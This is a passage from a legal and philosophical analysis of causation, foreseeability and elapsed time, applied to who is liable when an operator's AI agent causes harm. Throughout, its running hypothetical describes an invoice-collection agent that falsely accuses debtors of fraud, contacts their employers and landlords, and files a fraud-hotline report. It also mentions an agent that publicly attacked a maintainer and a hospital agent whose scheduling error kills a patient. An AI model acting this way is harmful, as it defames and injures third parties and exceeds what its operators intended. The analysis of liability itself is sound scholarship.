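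The word "chronologically" added little to their reasoning. They stressed that the fire was already out and that the demolition had caused the damage. They also distinguished an earlier case in which fire spread directly to a neighbour's property and a jury had to decide whether the owner was liable.

Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, describes a Texas case with an even shorter gap. A defective pump caught fire at a Texaco plant. Two hours later, after the fire was out, an employee slipped while taking a shortcut over a pipe rack still wet from the firefighting. The Texas Supreme Court held that the pump was "too remotely connected" with her injury. In the Texas and Pennsylvania cases, the emergency had ended and someone then did something new and dangerous, whereas the New York court had no proof that the column had stopped being dangerous during the seven weeks.

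Abrams defends traditional proximate cause against its many critics, but denies that distance between cause and effect breaks a causal chain. On this theory, a court should work backwards from the injury and stop once it has found enough causes to "absorb" responsibility. An earlier actor may then escape responsibility because someone closer to the harm is answerable for it. The theory gives the invoice firm little help with the agent's own decisions, because the agent cannot pay damages or take the blame. Michael Moore's argument that causal contribution fades with distance would help the firm more.

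Section 433 also has less influence now that the Third Restatement, as Steenson (2023) explains, relies on the harm-within-the-risk test instead. A court following that test can still consider what happened during a long delay, but it does not have to treat the delay as a separate factor.

### When the duty passes to someone else

Time can matter more directly when another person takes charge of a danger. Under section 452(1) of the Second Restatement, a third person's failure to prevent a harm does not normally relieve the person whose negligence threatened it of liability. Under section 452(2), however, that failure is a superseding cause if the duty to prevent the harm has shifted to the third person "because of lapse of time or otherwise".

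In *Braun v. New Hope Township* (2002), the South Dakota Supreme Court applied the exception to a damaged road sign. Floods had washed out a road, and the township had put a "ROAD CLOSED" sign in the middle of it. On 23 May 1997, a worker moving a wide farm implement pulled up the sign to get past and broke its post. He and a farmer, Scott Rozell, could only prop it against some rocks. Rozell promised to return and fix it but forgot. Two township board members then put the sign back, on the right-hand side of the road. About three weeks later, Larry Braun, who said he had not seen the sign, drove into the washout and was severely injured.

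The court held, four to one, that responsibility had shifted to the township because three weeks had passed, the township had a statutory duty to mark damaged roads, and it had already put the sign back. The majority worried that if Rozell and the worker's employer were liable after three weeks, nothing would prevent them from being liable after ten years. Justice Sabers thought three weeks was too short to settle the matter and wanted a jury to decide.

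Sabers had a point, because the majority's other two reasons would have applied equally if Braun had crashed an hour after the township replaced the sign. The delay mattered more in an Oklahoma case that the majority cited. A construction company left an open ditch beside a highway without warning signs, and the state accepted the work. Seven months later, a driver went into the ditch. By then the state, which had taken over the road, had had ample opportunity to put up a warning. The company was not liable, because it could not reasonably have expected the state to leave the public unprotected for so long.

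A duty can also shift to someone else in minutes. In one of the Restatement's examples, a workman forgets to put barriers around a trench and comes back to do it. His foreman sends him home, promises to deal with it, and then forgets too. The workman is not liable to the driver who falls into the trench that night.

The invoice firm could use this exception only if another person took over the duty to watch the agent. The agent cannot do so, because it owes nobody a legal duty. A monitoring company might, if it agreed to read the messages and had the power to stop them. If the firm merely stops watching, nobody has taken over, and the firm has the same duty on the thirtieth day as on the first.

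### Deadlines for suing

Most legal time limits end the right to sue without ending responsibility for the harm, and they apply even when nobody doubts who caused it. If the debtor waits 13 months to sue for defamation in England, she will normally lose, even if the firm's log proves that its agent sent the accusation. Such limits encourage people to sue while witnesses still remember what happened, and they let defendants stop worrying about old disputes.

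These limits also start at different moments:

| Rule | When the period starts | What happens when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Old year-and-a-day rule | When the victim is injured | A court must treat the injury as not having caused the death |
| One year for defamation in England | When the statement goes out | The claimant normally loses the right to sue |
| Three years under the EU Product Liability Directive | When the claimant knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable | The claimant can no longer start a case |
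| Ten years under the Directive, or 25 if a personal injury is slow to appear | When the product goes on the market or into service | The right to compensation ends, unless a case has already begun |

The debtor has a full year to sue for defamation, whether the agent sent the message ten minutes or thirty days after deployment. The ten-year limit does start before the harm, but it runs from the sale or first use of a product, and operators do not restart it by starting a fresh run.

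EU Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. As adopted in October 2024, it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. EU legislators justified the 1985 directive's ten-year limit on liability on the grounds that products age and safety standards rise, so unlimited liability would be unreasonable, and not on the grounds that a defect becomes less of a cause over time.

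Under the new Directive, a manufacturer can ordinarily defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, and that cause was within its control. A company that still updates its AI agent therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that the agent was safe when it was sold.

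When proof is difficult, the Directive helps the claimant, whereas the old year-and-a-day rule in homicide always favoured the defendant after a long delay, even when the medical evidence was clear. Under the Directive, if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove a defect or its causal link to the damage, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can then try to disprove it.

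None of this would help the debtor much against the invoice firm, because a business that only uses an agent is not usually its manufacturer. The Directive also covers harms such as death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury and damage to private property, but not lost wages by themselves. Its treatment of control is still a useful comparison for operators, because the firm could have changed the agent's instructions or switched it off at any time during the thirty days.

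### Noticing a danger one has started

More time can also make a person more responsible. In *R v Miller* (1983), James Miller fell asleep in an empty house with a lit cigarette in his hand. He woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep. The house caught fire. Miller had committed no crime when he dropped the cigarette, because he was asleep. The House of Lords still upheld his conviction for arson, because he had realised that he had started a danger and had done nothing about it, when he could at least have called the fire brigade.

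The interval between the dropped cigarette and the fire counted against Miller because it gave him a chance to act. If the house had burned before he woke, he would not have been guilty. The Court of Appeal extended this reasoning in *R v Evans* (2009). Gemma Evans gave heroin to her 16-year-old half-sister, who injected herself and showed signs of an overdose. Evans stayed with her but did not call for help, and the girl died. Under *Kennedy*, supplying the drug did not make Evans the cause of the death, but she was guilty of manslaughter because she had helped create a situation that she knew, or should have known, had become life-threatening, and then failed to take reasonable steps.

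Both are criminal cases about physical danger, so they do not by themselves make the invoice firm liable for a damaged reputation. Section 39 of the Third Restatement contains a similar duty in American civil law for people whose earlier conduct, even if blameless, creates a continuing risk of physical harm. The moral principle extends easily to other harms. Someone who starts a process, sees that it is hurting people and can easily end it has a strong reason to stop it.

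Suppose that on the third day the firm's manager finds in the log that the agent has falsely told one man's landlord that he is bankrupt. She leaves the agent running, much as an operator did in 2026 after an agent had publicly attacked a software maintainer. On the thirtieth day, the agent accuses the woman with the broken oven of fraud. Starting the agent may have been reasonable, but leaving it running after the third day was not. The firm is more to blame than if the agent had made the same accusation in its tenth minute, before anyone could have noticed a problem.

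If the manager never opens the log, *Miller* fits less well, because Miller had seen the mattress smouldering. The question is then closer to the one in *Evans*, whether she should have known. That depends on how much warning she had and how hard it would have been to look. Reading the messages sent to outsiders for five minutes a day would have taken her two and a half hours over the thirty days, which is little time for a firm that has given an agent its email account and told it to press people for money.

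If an intruder has locked the firm out of the account, the manager is not at fault for failing to stop the agent, though she should still warn the people it is likely to contact. If the firm never had a reliable way to stop the agent, it is at fault for having started it.

Stopping the agent may not be enough, either. The firm cannot recall the email to the debtor's employer, but it can write the same day to say that the accusation was false. If it knows the truth and waits a week while she remains suspended without pay, it has helped cause the loss of that week's wages.

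## The Morris worm: a program that did more damage than its author expected

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year computer science graduate student at Cornell University, released a program and soon lost control of it. According to the federal appeals ruling in his case, *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), he wanted to show how poor security was on the Internet, then a group of university, government and military networks. The program was a *worm*, which copied itself from one computer to another by exploiting security weaknesses and guessing passwords. Morris meant it to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed.

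Morris knew that the worm could crash a computer if too many copies ran on it at once. He therefore made it check each computer for an existing copy, and normally move on if the computer reported one. But other programmers could protect their computers by making them report a copy falsely, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He thought any surplus copies would do little harm, because shutting a computer down killed the worm, and people typically did that every week or two.

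Morris badly underestimated how often the worm would check a computer for an existing copy. He had programmed it to install another copy on every seventh check that found one, so a computer with seven such checks between shutdowns would gain one extra copy, but a computer with 700 would gain a hundred. Each new copy then checked other computers, which made the problem worse. Many machines around the country crashed or stopped responding.

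When Morris realised what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard. They eventually sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and prevent reinfection, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. The worm affected universities, military sites and medical research facilities, and dealing with it cost each site an estimated $200 to more than $53,000. A jury convicted Morris. The judge fined him $10,050, put him on probation for three years, and ordered him to do 400 hours of unpaid community work and to cover what it cost to supervise him.

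The warning is good evidence that Morris did not want the crashes, but it excuses him only a little. He had deliberately made the worm hard for other programmers to find and kill, and he had released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide where it came from. If he could do little by the time he noticed the problem, that was largely because of choices he had made before release.

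### What Morris had to intend

Prosecutors charged Morris under a section of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The section punished anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby damages information or prevents its authorised use, causing losses of at least $1,000 in a year. Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. If he was right, the government had to prove that he meant to stop people using their computers.

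The records of Congress gave some support to Morris's view that the law required intent to cause damage. A Senate report described the section as a way to punish people who intentionally alter, damage or destroy data, and a House report called the offence a "malicious damage" felony. The Second Circuit nevertheless rejected his reading, partly because of how the law had changed. The 1984 version had stated the required mental state twice, once for the access and once for the damage, and in 1986 Congress kept only the first. The court also noted that Congress's concern about punishing people who open someone else's files by accident related to access, not damage.

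The government therefore had to prove only that Morris intended the break-ins. He already had the required intent when he released the worm, and later events mattered only in deciding whether it had caused enough loss. He did not expect the worm to spread so fast, but that was not a defence.

The worm's ability to spread by itself helped the prosecution. Morris had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and he argued that he had at most exceeded that permission. The appeals judges agreed with the trial judge that he had designed the worm to reach computers where he had no account.

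The case is weaker evidence against the decision claim than it may seem. Every copy of the worm followed a rule that Morris had written, so in a sense he had made all its decisions in advance. Nobody at the invoice firm wrote a rule telling the agent to contact an employer. The holding also interprets a single criminal statute, which Congress could have written to require intent to cause damage. Finally, the holding depends on Morris having meant to break in, and an operator usually has no such intention when an AI agent breaks into a computer on its own initiative.

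### Kind, manner and extent

Negligence depends on foreseeability rather than intent. Three British decisions from the early 1960s distinguish between the kind of harm, how it happened and its extent.

The decision about kind of harm is *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. The Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, decided the case. Merrills recounts in *Policy and Remoteness* that the ship spilled oil into Sydney harbour while refuelling. Over that day and the next, wind and tide carried the oil to a wharf whose owners were repairing another ship with welding equipment. Molten metal fell from the wharf and ignited some floating cotton waste or rag, starting a fire.

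The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. Even the wharf's owners insisted at the trial that the ship must have spilled petrol, arguing that furnace oil could not have caught fire.

The wharf owners would still have won under *Re Polemis*, a 1921 decision. In that case, stevedores carelessly knocked a board into a ship's hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour and destroyed the ship. Nobody could have anticipated the spark, but the Court of Appeal held the defendants liable because the fire was a "direct" result of their carelessness. The oil had also fouled the wharf owners' slipways, a minor but foreseeable harm, and the owners argued that carelessness about this harm made the defendants in their case liable for the fire as well.

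The Privy Council rejected the *Polemis* rule. It held that the damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen", and that a fouled slipway and a burning wharf were different kinds of damage. Viscount Simonds added that it would be equally wrong for a defendant to escape liability for indirect damage if he could reasonably have foreseen the events that led to it. On this approach, a long chain of steps does not protect a defendant who could have foreseen the outcome.

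The House of Lords' decision in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) concerns how harm comes about. On 8 November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it, during a tea break. An eight-year-old boy and his ten-year-old uncle took one of the lamps down the manhole to explore. After they climbed out, the younger boy tripped over the lamp and knocked it into the hole. Paraffin escaped, vaporised and exploded, sending flames about thirty feet into the air. The boy fell in and suffered severe burns.

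Expert witnesses agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion, and the Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim for that reason. The House of Lords allowed it because anyone could have foreseen that a child might burn himself with a paraffin lamp, and the boy's injuries were mainly burns. Lord Reid said that the accident came from "a known source of danger" that had behaved unpredictably, and that this was no defence. Lord Pearce thought that demanding too much precision would be unfair to victims, because accidents can happen in countless ways.

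The defendant can still escape liability if something entirely separate causes the harm. In an earlier case, a man carrying a tea urn let it slip and scalded some children. Lord Reid agreed that if the ceiling had fallen and upset the urn, the manageress's failure to move the children out of the way would not have made her employer liable.

*Smith v Leech Brain* (1962) is about the extent of harm. Quimbee's *Smith v Leech Brain & Co Ltd* dates the accident to 15 August 1950, when a spray of molten metal burned the lip of a man who worked beside a galvanising tank. Many other firms already sheltered such workers in enclosed spaces with windows. The burn turned cancerous, and he died in October 1953. Tay's *Foreseeability and the "Egg-Shell Skull" Cases* (1963) explains that the tissue of his lip was already pre-malignant and that the burn set off the cancer.

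Lord Parker held the employer liable for the death. Liability required only that the employer could foresee a burn, not that the burn would kill this man. Lawyers call this the "egg-shell skull" rule, because a defendant who carelessly injures someone with an unusually thin skull has to pay for the whole injury. Tay agreed with Lord Parker that the rule had survived *The Wagon Mound*, but acknowledged that other scholars disagreed.

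The rule is easier to defend as a rule about liability than about blame. Someone has to bear the cost of the death, and it seems fairer to put it on the careless employer than on the widow. But the employer was no more careless than it would have been if the burn had healed in a week. The Privy Council had said that it was unjust to make someone pay for grave and unforeseeable consequences after a slight fault. Lord Parker's decision permits that if the grave harm results from a foreseeable kind of injury.

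| What the defendant did not foresee | Is it a defence? | The worm | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of harm | Yes, if a reasonable person would not have foreseen it either | Morris foresaw crashes and tried to prevent them | A careful firm would expect that false accusations might damage a debtor's reputation |
| The exact manner | Usually not | The worm asked its question far more often than he had estimated | The agent used a confidential fraud hotline |
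| The extent | No | Computers crashed around the country | The debtor's suspension lasts a year |

If a university had sued Morris for negligence, these rules would not have helped him much. He had predicted that too many copies would crash a computer, and the precaution he took against it was inadequate. His mistake about the copying rate affected how quickly the crashes came and how many there were.

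### When the same accident fits two descriptions

The line between kind and manner is less clear than the table suggests. In *Hughes*, Lord Sorn, one of the Scottish judges, thought that the explosion differed in kind from anything foreseeable. In the House of Lords, Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and explosion "too fine to warrant acceptance". Lord Sorn classified the accident by its mechanism, while Lord Jenkins classified it by the danger that the lamp posed.

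Nine months later, the Court of Appeal ruled against another burned claimant in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). An asbestos and cement cover had slipped into a bath of molten chemicals at a factory. A minute or two later, a reaction that nobody then had reason to expect made the liquid erupt, burning the claimant, who was standing nearby. A splash from the falling cover would have been foreseeable and could have burned him too, but the judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

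Lord Pearce, who sat in both cases, could point to a real difference between them, since most of the steps that led to the explosion in *Hughes* were foreseeable, including the children's visit and the mishandling of the lamp. But the bath of molten chemicals, like the lamp, was a known source of danger that behaved unpredictably. A court that wanted to help the factory worker could have called his injury a burn from hot liquid and relied on *Hughes*.

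The same uncertainty affects AI agents in English law. Freshfields quotes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer (roughly, what this report calls an operator) is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". This wording concerns the kind of act, whereas the test in *The Wagon Mound* concerns the kind of damage. So even though harm to the debtor's reputation was foreseeable, the invoice firm could dispute how broadly to describe the hotline report.

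Pinsent Masons also quotes the taskforce as saying that much will depend on the system's capabilities, its autonomy and the supervision that someone exercised, or should have exercised, over it. These factors may help a judge decide what a reasonable operator would have expected, but they do not determine how broadly the judge should describe what happened. The taskforce's statement is also not binding.

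### Abungu's proposal for American courts

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects this choice of description to decide many American cases about AI agents. If courts accept a defendant's narrow description, an agent's unpredictability could protect the people responsible for the agent.

Some scholars think unpredictability is an obstacle to liability. Yavar Bathaee, whose work Abungu discusses, asks how a reasonable person could foresee what an AI system will do if its own builders cannot. Abungu answers that the builders chose to make it unpredictable. He calls their decisions "abstraction choices". Engineers often define a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, treats water and beans as inputs and does not consider where they come from. AI developers similarly give a system an objective and let it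 work out its own methods, because this produces better results than writing every rule by hand. Abungu thinks it is unfair for developers to rely in court on unpredictability they accepted in exchange for better performance.

Abungu overstates how much choice developers have. He suggests simpler alternatives such as decision trees, which people can inspect, but no decision tree could read ninety invoices and negotiate with the debtors. In practice, a developer mostly chooses whether to build an agent at all. A more modest version of his argument still has force. People who use an unpredictable tool for its benefits have little ground to complain when they are held responsible for what it unexpectedly does. That would apply to an operator who chose to run an agent without reviewing its work, although Abungu limits his proposal to developers.

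American courts consider foreseeability at three stages of a negligence case. A judge first decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. A jury then usually decides whether the defendant breached that duty by acting carelessly, and whether the carelessness was a proximate cause of the injury. Abungu's proposal has three parts:

1. **Keep the rules that already favour victims.** Courts in some states, such as Oregon, effectively presume that harm was foreseeable when they decide whether there was a duty.
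2. **Use broad categories at the duty stage elsewhere.** Courts in states such as New York examine the particular circumstances before they recognise a duty. Abungu wants them to treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it results from an agent's misuse, malfunction or *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. States such as Iowa already presume a duty but let judges set it aside for policy reasons, and he would allow this only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security.
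3. **Leave the details to the jury.** Juries would still examine the particular facts when they decide on breach and proximate cause.

He illustrates the proposal with a hospital that uses an AI agent to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly gives a critically ill heart patient a low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The family sues the company that developed the agent.

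If the court describes the harm narrowly, the family has to show that this particular scheduling error was foreseeable. The developer replies that it designed the agent to make the hospital more efficient, and that the error came from an interaction between the agent's planning methods and the hospital's data that no reasonable developer could have anticipated. A judge who accepts this may end the case before a jury hears it.

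On Abungu's broad description, the judge asks only whether an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction injured someone. It did, so the developer owed a duty, and the family can then argue that the developer was careless. They could still lose if a jury finds that the developer tested the agent properly.

A natural description between these two is that a scheduling agent may put an urgent patient behind a less urgent one. Hardly anyone would call that unforeseeable. The developer's version sounds novel because it includes the technical mechanism, which under *Hughes* is part of the manner of the harm. American law is less settled. Abungu notes that a claim there can fail on proximate cause because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events.

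### If every harm is foreseeable

A critic could object that any harm is foreseeable if it is described abstractly enough. Anyone can foresee that an agent might malfunction and hurt somebody. If that is enough, foreseeability no longer separates careless developers from unlucky ones. If the Privy Council had described the harm in *The Wagon Mound* as "damage to property from spilled oil", it would have had to decide the case the other way.

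Abungu replies that his proposed duty covers only personal injury, which tort law has long treated as especially serious, and excludes purely financial losses. He adds that a developer who owes this duty can still avoid liability by persuading a jury that it took reasonable care or that the specific harm was unforeseeable.

The reply works at the duty stage, where Abungu accepts that foreseeability will exclude very little. But it postpones the disagreement about description. The hospital's developer can repeat its story about an unexpected interaction when the jury considers proximate cause, and the proposal gives jurors no rule for choosing between the narrow description and the broad one. It does ensure that the family's case reaches the jury, which may be worth a good deal to them in a settlement.

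The tort scholars Gregory Keating and Dilan Esper doubt that liability for unforeseeable harm makes anyone more careful, since people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu partly agrees but argues that such liability may encourage general precautions, such as using more transparent models. He also thinks that compensating victims is reason enough to impose it. That second argument supports liability without showing that the developer did anything blameworthy.

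Abungu's rule would not directly help the debtor in the invoice case, because she is suing an operator and has suffered no physical injury. The reasoning might extend to her reputation, which Abungu notes tort law also protects more strongly than purely financial interests. Maarten Herbosch, another scholar he discusses, would allow liability whenever a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, and this rule would cover the firm.

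One way to keep the description from becoming too broad is to ask what the defendant could have done with it beforehand. If the firm's manager foresees only that "the agent may cause harm", she can do nothing about it, except perhaps not use an agent. Foreseeing that "the agent may tell outsiders something false about a debtor" gives her a reason to approve every message to a third party. Foreseeing that "the agent may find a confidential fraud hotline and file a report there" would hardly change what she ought to do, since the same approval step would catch the report as long as it covered web forms as well as email. Her failure to imagine the hotline therefore does little to excuse her.

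This approach leaves hard cases. More care with the oil in Sydney harbour would have prevented the fire, but on the trial judge's findings nobody had reason to think of fire when deciding how much care to take. If an agent caused a kind of harm that nobody had reason to consider, its operator would have the same defence as the shipping company, even if the operator had been careless about something else.

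## Michael Moore's argument that causal contribution fades with distance

The legal philosopher Michael Moore offers operators a defence that does not depend on how a court describes the harm. In *Causation and Responsibility* (2009), he argues that a cause literally weakens as its influence passes through more events. If he is right, each event between deployment and the false accusation reduces the invoice firm's contribution to the accusation, even if the firm could have foreseen every event.

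Beebee (2013), in *Legal Responsibility and Scalar Causation*, explains and criticises this view. Moore's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's responsibility for an outcome depends on how much they causally contributed to it.
2. Causal contribution comes in degrees.
3. A cause contributes less to an effect the more events lie between them.
4. Therefore, other things being equal, a person is less responsible for an outcome the more events lie between it and what they did.

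Moore uses examples to support the idea that causal contribution fades. Julius Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may be a but-for cause of a modern company's lost sale, but it hardly counts compared with a contractor's leak of the company's trade secrets last month. Similarly, a streetcar driver who speeds early in his journey arrives at a spot just as a tree falls there and injures a passenger. Moore thinks too many events separate the speeding from the injury. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, quote his advice to lawmakers to "draw the line for liability somewhere on the scale of causal contribution".

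Moore nevertheless rejects the doctrine that a voluntary act cuts the causal chain. He thinks the law's causal terms should refer to a real relation rather than to judges' views about policy, and he finds no real difference between an "intervening" cause and any other. He also believes that free acts have earlier causes, as other events do. When Kennedy handed Bosque the syringe, Bosque's decision to inject himself could be entirely free and still be an effect of what Kennedy did. Moore therefore treats the decision as one more event in the existing chain, whereas Hart and Honoré's principle treats it as the start of a new one. For Moore, an accomplice who lures a victim into an alley is a cause of the murder, though usually a lesser one than the killer.

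Two versions of the invoice case can test this theory and its rivals. In the short chain, the agent makes two decisions after deployment. It looks up the debtor's employer, then sends the false accusation. In the long chain, it makes twenty decisions, each depending on the one before, and the last is to send the same accusation. In both versions, the firm gives the same instructions and permissions and reviews nothing.

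On Moore's theory, the firm is less responsible when the causal chain is longer. He writes that causal strength diminishes "in proportion to the number of events", so on a strict reading the firm's contribution through twenty decisions would be a tenth of its contribution through two. The firm would not have to show that the agent was free, or even more like a person than a tool. But the theory supports only the claim that intervening decisions reduce responsibility, not the claim that elapsed time does. Baron and colleagues describe Moore's measure as closeness in time, but the passage Beebee quotes is about events, and if the measure is events, an agent that waits thirty days for a reply adds almost nothing to the chain.

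### The trouble with counting events

Beebee's main objection is that nobody can count events in the way Moore needs. A wedding is one event, but it contains the bride's entrance, the vows and the hymns, and each hymn contains verses. Unless there is a natural place to stop dividing, any two events have indefinitely many others between them.

The agent's log doesn't solve this problem, because a programmer decides what the log counts as a step. One log might record "found employer" as a single line, and another might list all forty searches involved. If responsibility fell as the number of steps rose, the firm could reduce its share by telling the agent to work in smaller steps.

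Beebee accepts for the sake of argument that Moore can rank causes along a single chain. The firm's deployment would then be less of a cause than the agent's last decision. But to compare the short chain with the long one, Moore needs a measure that works across cases. Someone can know that Birmingham is far from Brisbane and Aachen is far from Auckland without knowing which distance is greater.

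She also doubts that any such measure could fit existing law. New Zealand's Treaty of Waitangi Act of 1975 set up a tribunal to hear Māori claims about government policies dating back to 1840, so the law there recognises harmful effects across about 170 years. Moore's streetcar driver escapes responsibility after perhaps an hour. It is hard to imagine a single scale on which causation fades within an hour in one case but lasts 170 years in the other.

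The streetcar example has a simpler explanation. Speeding is careless because it leads to collisions, and it does not make a tree more likely to fall on a streetcar. The harm-within-the-risk test therefore excludes the passenger's injury without any claim that causation has faded. The same test would not exclude the debtor's suspension.

Alexander (2011), in *Michael Moore and the Mysteries of Causation in the Law*, also finds that Moore's graded causation gives counterintuitive results. He goes further than Beebee because he does not believe that causing harm affects what a criminal deserves. On that view, a longer causal chain cannot reduce culpability.

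### Whether one cause can be more of a cause than another

Much of the recent work on degrees of causation comes from the ethics of war. In *Causal Contribution in War*, Beebee and Kaiserman discuss the argument that civilians who vote for an unjust war, write propaganda or make munitions are not legitimate targets, because their contributions are too small or too remote. Philosophers in this debate call a person "liable" to harm if harming them to stop a threat would not wrong them. Liability in this sense differs from a legal duty to pay compensation, but the arguments about contribution apply to both.

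Sartorio (2020), in *More of a Cause?*, argues that causal contributions do not come in degrees. Her summary, *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, uses the example of a bean dish. Black beans make up most of the dish, but any other beans would have done. The recipe needs only a little cilantro, but no other herb would give the same taste. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish, and the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio thinks there is no principled way to say which contributes more overall, and concludes that the question makes no sense.

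Her two measures also give different results for the invoice firm. Deployment is equally necessary in both chains, because neither would have led to an accusation without it. But if any decision might have gone another way, deployment comes closer to guaranteeing the accusation when two decisions follow it than when twenty do. If Sartorio is right, the firm is simply a cause in both chains, and any difference in its responsibility must come from something else.

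Baron and colleagues, who include Beebee, add that we don't need degrees of causation to explain why one person is more to blame than another. Suppose one person's dumping puts ten litres of poison into a lake, while nearly all the poison another person dumps evaporates before reaching it. The first person is more to blame, and an obvious reason is that he caused more pollution, so we don't need to add that he was "more of a cause". They argue that differences in carelessness, or in how necessary or sufficient each person's action was, can also explain differences in blame without degrees of causation.

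Baron and colleagues also argue that the various measures cannot be combined into one overall ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining several rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, such as that no single ranking should always decide the result. Baron and colleagues apply his theorem to causes. One worry is that it would equally rule out degrees of responsibility. They reply that people do not generally add legal, moral and other kinds of responsibility together. This reply is weak, because moral blame alone depends on several things that can rank people differently, including how careless they were and how much harm they did.

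Their simpler argument is more damaging to Moore. If a lawyer for the firm said, without appealing to causal strength, that twenty decisions make the firm less responsible than two, the lawyer would have to explain why the number matters morally. Moore's metaphysics was supposed to explain that.

Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, takes a position between Moore and Sartorio. He denies that causation itself comes in degrees, but thinks that several events can contribute to different degrees to causing one outcome, much as co-authors can contribute unequally to a book. He bases each event's share on how close it comes to being sufficient for the outcome. In one of his examples, an outcome has a probability of 0.9 given one cause and the background conditions, and 0.2 given the other cause and those conditions. Their shares are 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.82, and 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.18. He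 argues that a defendant should pay only for the share that their wrongdoing contributed.

On this account, the firm's share depends on which facts belong to the background, so extra links do not automatically reduce it. If a victim does the only reasonable thing in the circumstances and is harmed, the victim's act is background, and the person who created the danger is still fully responsible. If all twenty of the agent's decisions were normal for such a system, they would be background too, and the firm would contribute as much through the long chain as through the short one. If an outsider planted a forged document that changed the agent's eleventh decision, the forgery would be a separate contribution and would reduce the firm's share. The reduction would be the same if the forgery had changed the first of two decisions.

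Kaiserman's measure gives a definite answer only after someone decides what is normal for an AI agent. That is difficult because "normal" can mean common, working as designed, or acceptable. Sending a false accusation might be common among agents under pressure to collect debts, though nobody designed them to do it and nobody finds it acceptable.

In *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, Victor Tadros is mostly sceptical that the size of someone's causal contribution matters much, even if it can be measured. He does argue that both culpability and causation affect what someone may have to suffer to protect the victim, and that neither replaces the other. In his example, Veronica and Wilma each post a letter instructing a hit man to kill Dan, but Wilma's gets lost. The women are equally culpable, but only Veronica causes the hit man to threaten Dan.

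Under that combination, the long chain does not reduce the firm's responsibility, since the firm caused the accusation in both cases. Tadros also connects what may be done to a person with that person's duties. He thinks even an innocent bystander can have an enforceable duty to save Dan if the burden is small. The firm's duty to correct the accusation is stronger than a bystander's, and no more burdensome after twenty decisions than after two.

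### Whether another person's choice reduces blame

Moore, Sartorio and Kaiserman all deny that a later free act has a special power to end an earlier person's responsibility. Michael Zimmerman defended a similar conclusion about moral responsibility in "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985). He thought a second person's choice can reduce the first person's responsibility only because other people's actions, and the consequences that depend on them, are often hard to foresee and control. If the first person had enough foresight and control, the second person's choice adds someone else to blame without reducing the blame on the first.

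This sounds odd to anyone who thinks of blame as a fixed amount that people must share, a view Zimmerman also rejected. Suppose two people, acting independently, shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If they had to split a fixed amount of blame, each would be half as guilty as a lone killer. But each did everything a lone killer does, and the other's shot made neither of them less cruel or less effective.

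Philosophers disagree about a variation in which the victim is so tough that only both bullets together can kill him. Zimmerman thought each killer would still be fully responsible for the death. On Kaiserman's account, each killer only contributes to the death and so is less responsible for it. The same would be true of a single killer if the other bullet came from a gun that fell off a shelf, so on this account a person can be partly responsible for a death without anyone being responsible for the rest.

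Compensation is different because the victim's loss is a fixed amount. If the debtor loses £6,000 in wages, a court can order the firm to pay £4,000 and the agent's developer £2,000. The developer's payment reduces what the firm owes, but it does not make the firm's decision to leave the agent unsupervised any more careful.

In a lawsuit against Snapchat that Abrams recounts, a court declined to treat the last wrongdoer as the only one who could be responsible. Snapchat offered a "Speed Filter" that put a user's speed on a photo or video. In 2015 a driver using it hit another car at 107 miles per hour and severely injured a man, who sued Snapchat. A trial court dismissed his claim, partly because the driver had broken the law and ignored a warning in the app. In 2022 the Georgia Supreme Court revived it, holding that the question was whether a prudent manufacturer would have foreseen an appreciable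 risk of harm from the design.

If a human's free choice does not by itself reduce the firm's blame, an AI agent's choice cannot do so either. The agent's twenty decisions lessen the firm's blame only to the extent that they reduced the firm's foresight or control.

But foresight and control may not explain everything. Suppose a man plants a bomb outside an enemy's house and lights the fuse, which goes out. A stranger with his own grudge happens to pass, relights the fuse and kills the enemy. Although the first man foresaw and wanted the death, he seems less responsible for it than if his own flame had reached the bomb. The same would seem true if lightning had relit the fuse, so the stranger's free will cannot be the reason. In both versions, the first man's attempt had failed and the death then depended on a coincidence.

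### Fragile and robust causes

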